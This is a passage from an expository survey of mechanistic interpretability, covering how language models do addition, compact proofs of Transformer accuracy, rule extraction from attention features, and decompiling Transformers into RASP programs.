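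The two accounts may be more compatible than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled each unit's total input, whereas Nikankin and colleagues classified the resulting activation. Suppose a unit's input is cos(2π(t − 8)/10), where t is the sum of the two numbers, and the unit fires only if this input exceeds 0.9. The input has a period of 10, equalling 1 when t ends in 8 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the unit follows the rule "fire if the sum ends in 8". It would be correct to describe this unit either as part of a trigonometric code or as a heuristic.

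Neither account includes the column addition with carrying that children learn. These models read a number such as 226 as a single token, so they have no separate digits to carry. Both research groups expect models that read one digit at a time to work differently, at least in part.

### Measuring an explanation by the proof it allows

These tests all yield percentages that are hard to compare. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs about a network's accuracy as a common measure. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, or a proof of higher accuracy.

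Researchers trained 151 small Transformers to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers, then copy whatever they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the inputs are 50, 49 and two much smaller numbers, 50 gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets nearly all the rest.

The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. A shorter one uses the fact that each network's calculation divides into three separate paths, so a network that is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers must also be right on inputs that mix them. The shortest proofs also use the explanation in terms of size and copying. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

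| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| nothing about the inside of the network | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| the division into three paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| the full explanation, with careful estimates of what it leaves out | 2 million | 70.2% |
| the full explanation, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks' real accuracy is 99.9% in every row. A guarantee of 70.2% means that the proof cannot rule out errors on the other 29.8% of inputs, not that the explanation is wrong about them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards accuracy and simplicity together, which fidelity alone does not. An exact decision tree with 2⁶⁴ leaves has perfect fidelity, but checking it leaf by leaf would save no work.

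The guarantees fall because small unexplained errors add up. Suppose an explanation covers ten parts of a network and is off by up to 0.1 on each, and the right answer scores 0.5 higher than the next-best one. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and typically total about 0.3, which is too small to change the answer. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all ten errors go in the same direction and total 1.0. Unless someone can explain why this never happens, the proof can't rule out a wrong answer.

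Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the table that determines how much attention each number gets. One pattern, "larger numbers get more", is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole table with it causes only a small error. But the table is the product of several smaller tables. When they simplified each of these separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the maximum possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Errors had built up in a similar way in Towell and Shavlik's extracted rules.

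Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could understand for why such errors do not build up. If so, a network's reliability could depend partly on facts that no compact set of rules captures, even when its main algorithm is known. This comes closer to Smolensky's strong claim than the existence of messy units does. It is still a conjecture, based on one-layer networks with a very simple task, and a proof about typical errors instead of the worst case might avoid the problem.

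### Rules for attention features

In 2025 and 2026, some researchers returned to extracting explicit rules, now from inside Transformers. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small and asked what turns each feature on. An attention head scores every earlier word against the current one, then adds up the information it copies from those words in proportion to their scores. For any pair of input features, the head's learned weights therefore determine how strongly one attends to the other and whether the copied information raises or lowers the output feature.

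This gives three kinds of rule. A skip-gram rule turns a feature on when one item appears somewhere before another, as in "a Canadian city … speaks → English". An absence rule suppresses the feature, as in "Montreal … speaks", where English is no longer the likely next word. A counting rule covers cases where both kinds apply and the outcome depends on which pattern occurs more often. Absence rules work like "penguin" in the earlier example of a unit for "can fly". Anyone who looks only at texts that activate a feature can easily miss them, because a suppressed feature is inactive.

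About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well, though the fit was worse in higher layers. Absence rules were common even in the first layer, where they affected more than a quarter of the features according to the paper's abstract and more than a third according to its introduction. These results probably overstate how well the rules work, because Friedman and colleagues tested them on the 100 passages that activated a feature most strongly and on 100 that did not activate it at all, leaving out weak activations. The rules also inherit the errors of the sparse autoencoders that supply their terms. In the first layer, the conditions are ordinary words, but the conclusion is still a numbered feature that someone has to name.

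Attribution graphs also describe how features combine, by tracing which features in lower layers activate which features in higher ones while a model processes a particular text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes a version that replaces layers of ordinary hidden units with transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce those layers' outputs through more readable features. In its example, a feature for Michael Jordan and one for sport together activate a feature for a discussion of basketball. This resembles the rule "if Michael Jordan and sport, then basketball", but the graph covers only one run of the model and does not show that the rule holds for other texts. Friedman and colleagues add that such graphs take the pattern of attention as given, so they do not explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Their own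 rules are meant to explain this.

### From Transformers to programs

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract whole programs from Transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a Transformer. A program can select earlier positions, average the information there, and transform the result at each position. To find the most frequent symbol in "a b b", it could weight all three positions equally, which gives one third for a and two thirds for b, and then choose the larger. The program would be the same for an input of any length.

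The first of the method's two stages translates the Transformer into a program that gives exactly the same outputs, assuming that the operation that rescales the activations at each layer can be replaced by a simpler linear one. The program keeps a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. With four attention heads per layer, the number of variables grows from 2 to 11 after one layer, 56 after two and 281 after three. The full program is therefore too long to read, as with exact decision trees.

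The second stage makes the program shorter but no longer exact. It cuts every part whose removal hardly changes the outputs and, where possible, replaces tables of learned numbers with simple operations, such as checking whether two symbols are the same. Huang and colleagues accept the result as faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, it matches the network's predictions at every position the network was trained to predict. Requiring a match at every position is stricter than the usual definition of fidelity.

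This method often produced short, readable programs for small networks that also worked on inputs longer than those in training. Some programs found the most frequent symbol, some copied a sequence by looking up what had followed the current symbol before, and some checked brackets by counting them. TREPAN's trees had to agree only with a network's answers, whereas these programs keep the parts of the network that the answers depend on. The programs therefore do fairly well on all three standards of faithfulness, although their answers may differ from the network's on up to a tenth of inputs.

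The method failed on networks that could not handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that these networks rely on more tangled mechanisms that do not resemble programs. Similarly, some of Blair and Pollack's recurrent networks fitted their training strings without containing a finite automaton. But the assumption behind the first stage also tends to hold for the networks that generalise, so some of the failures may come from the translation. The second stage is also not guaranteed to find a short program, so its failure does not prove that none exists.
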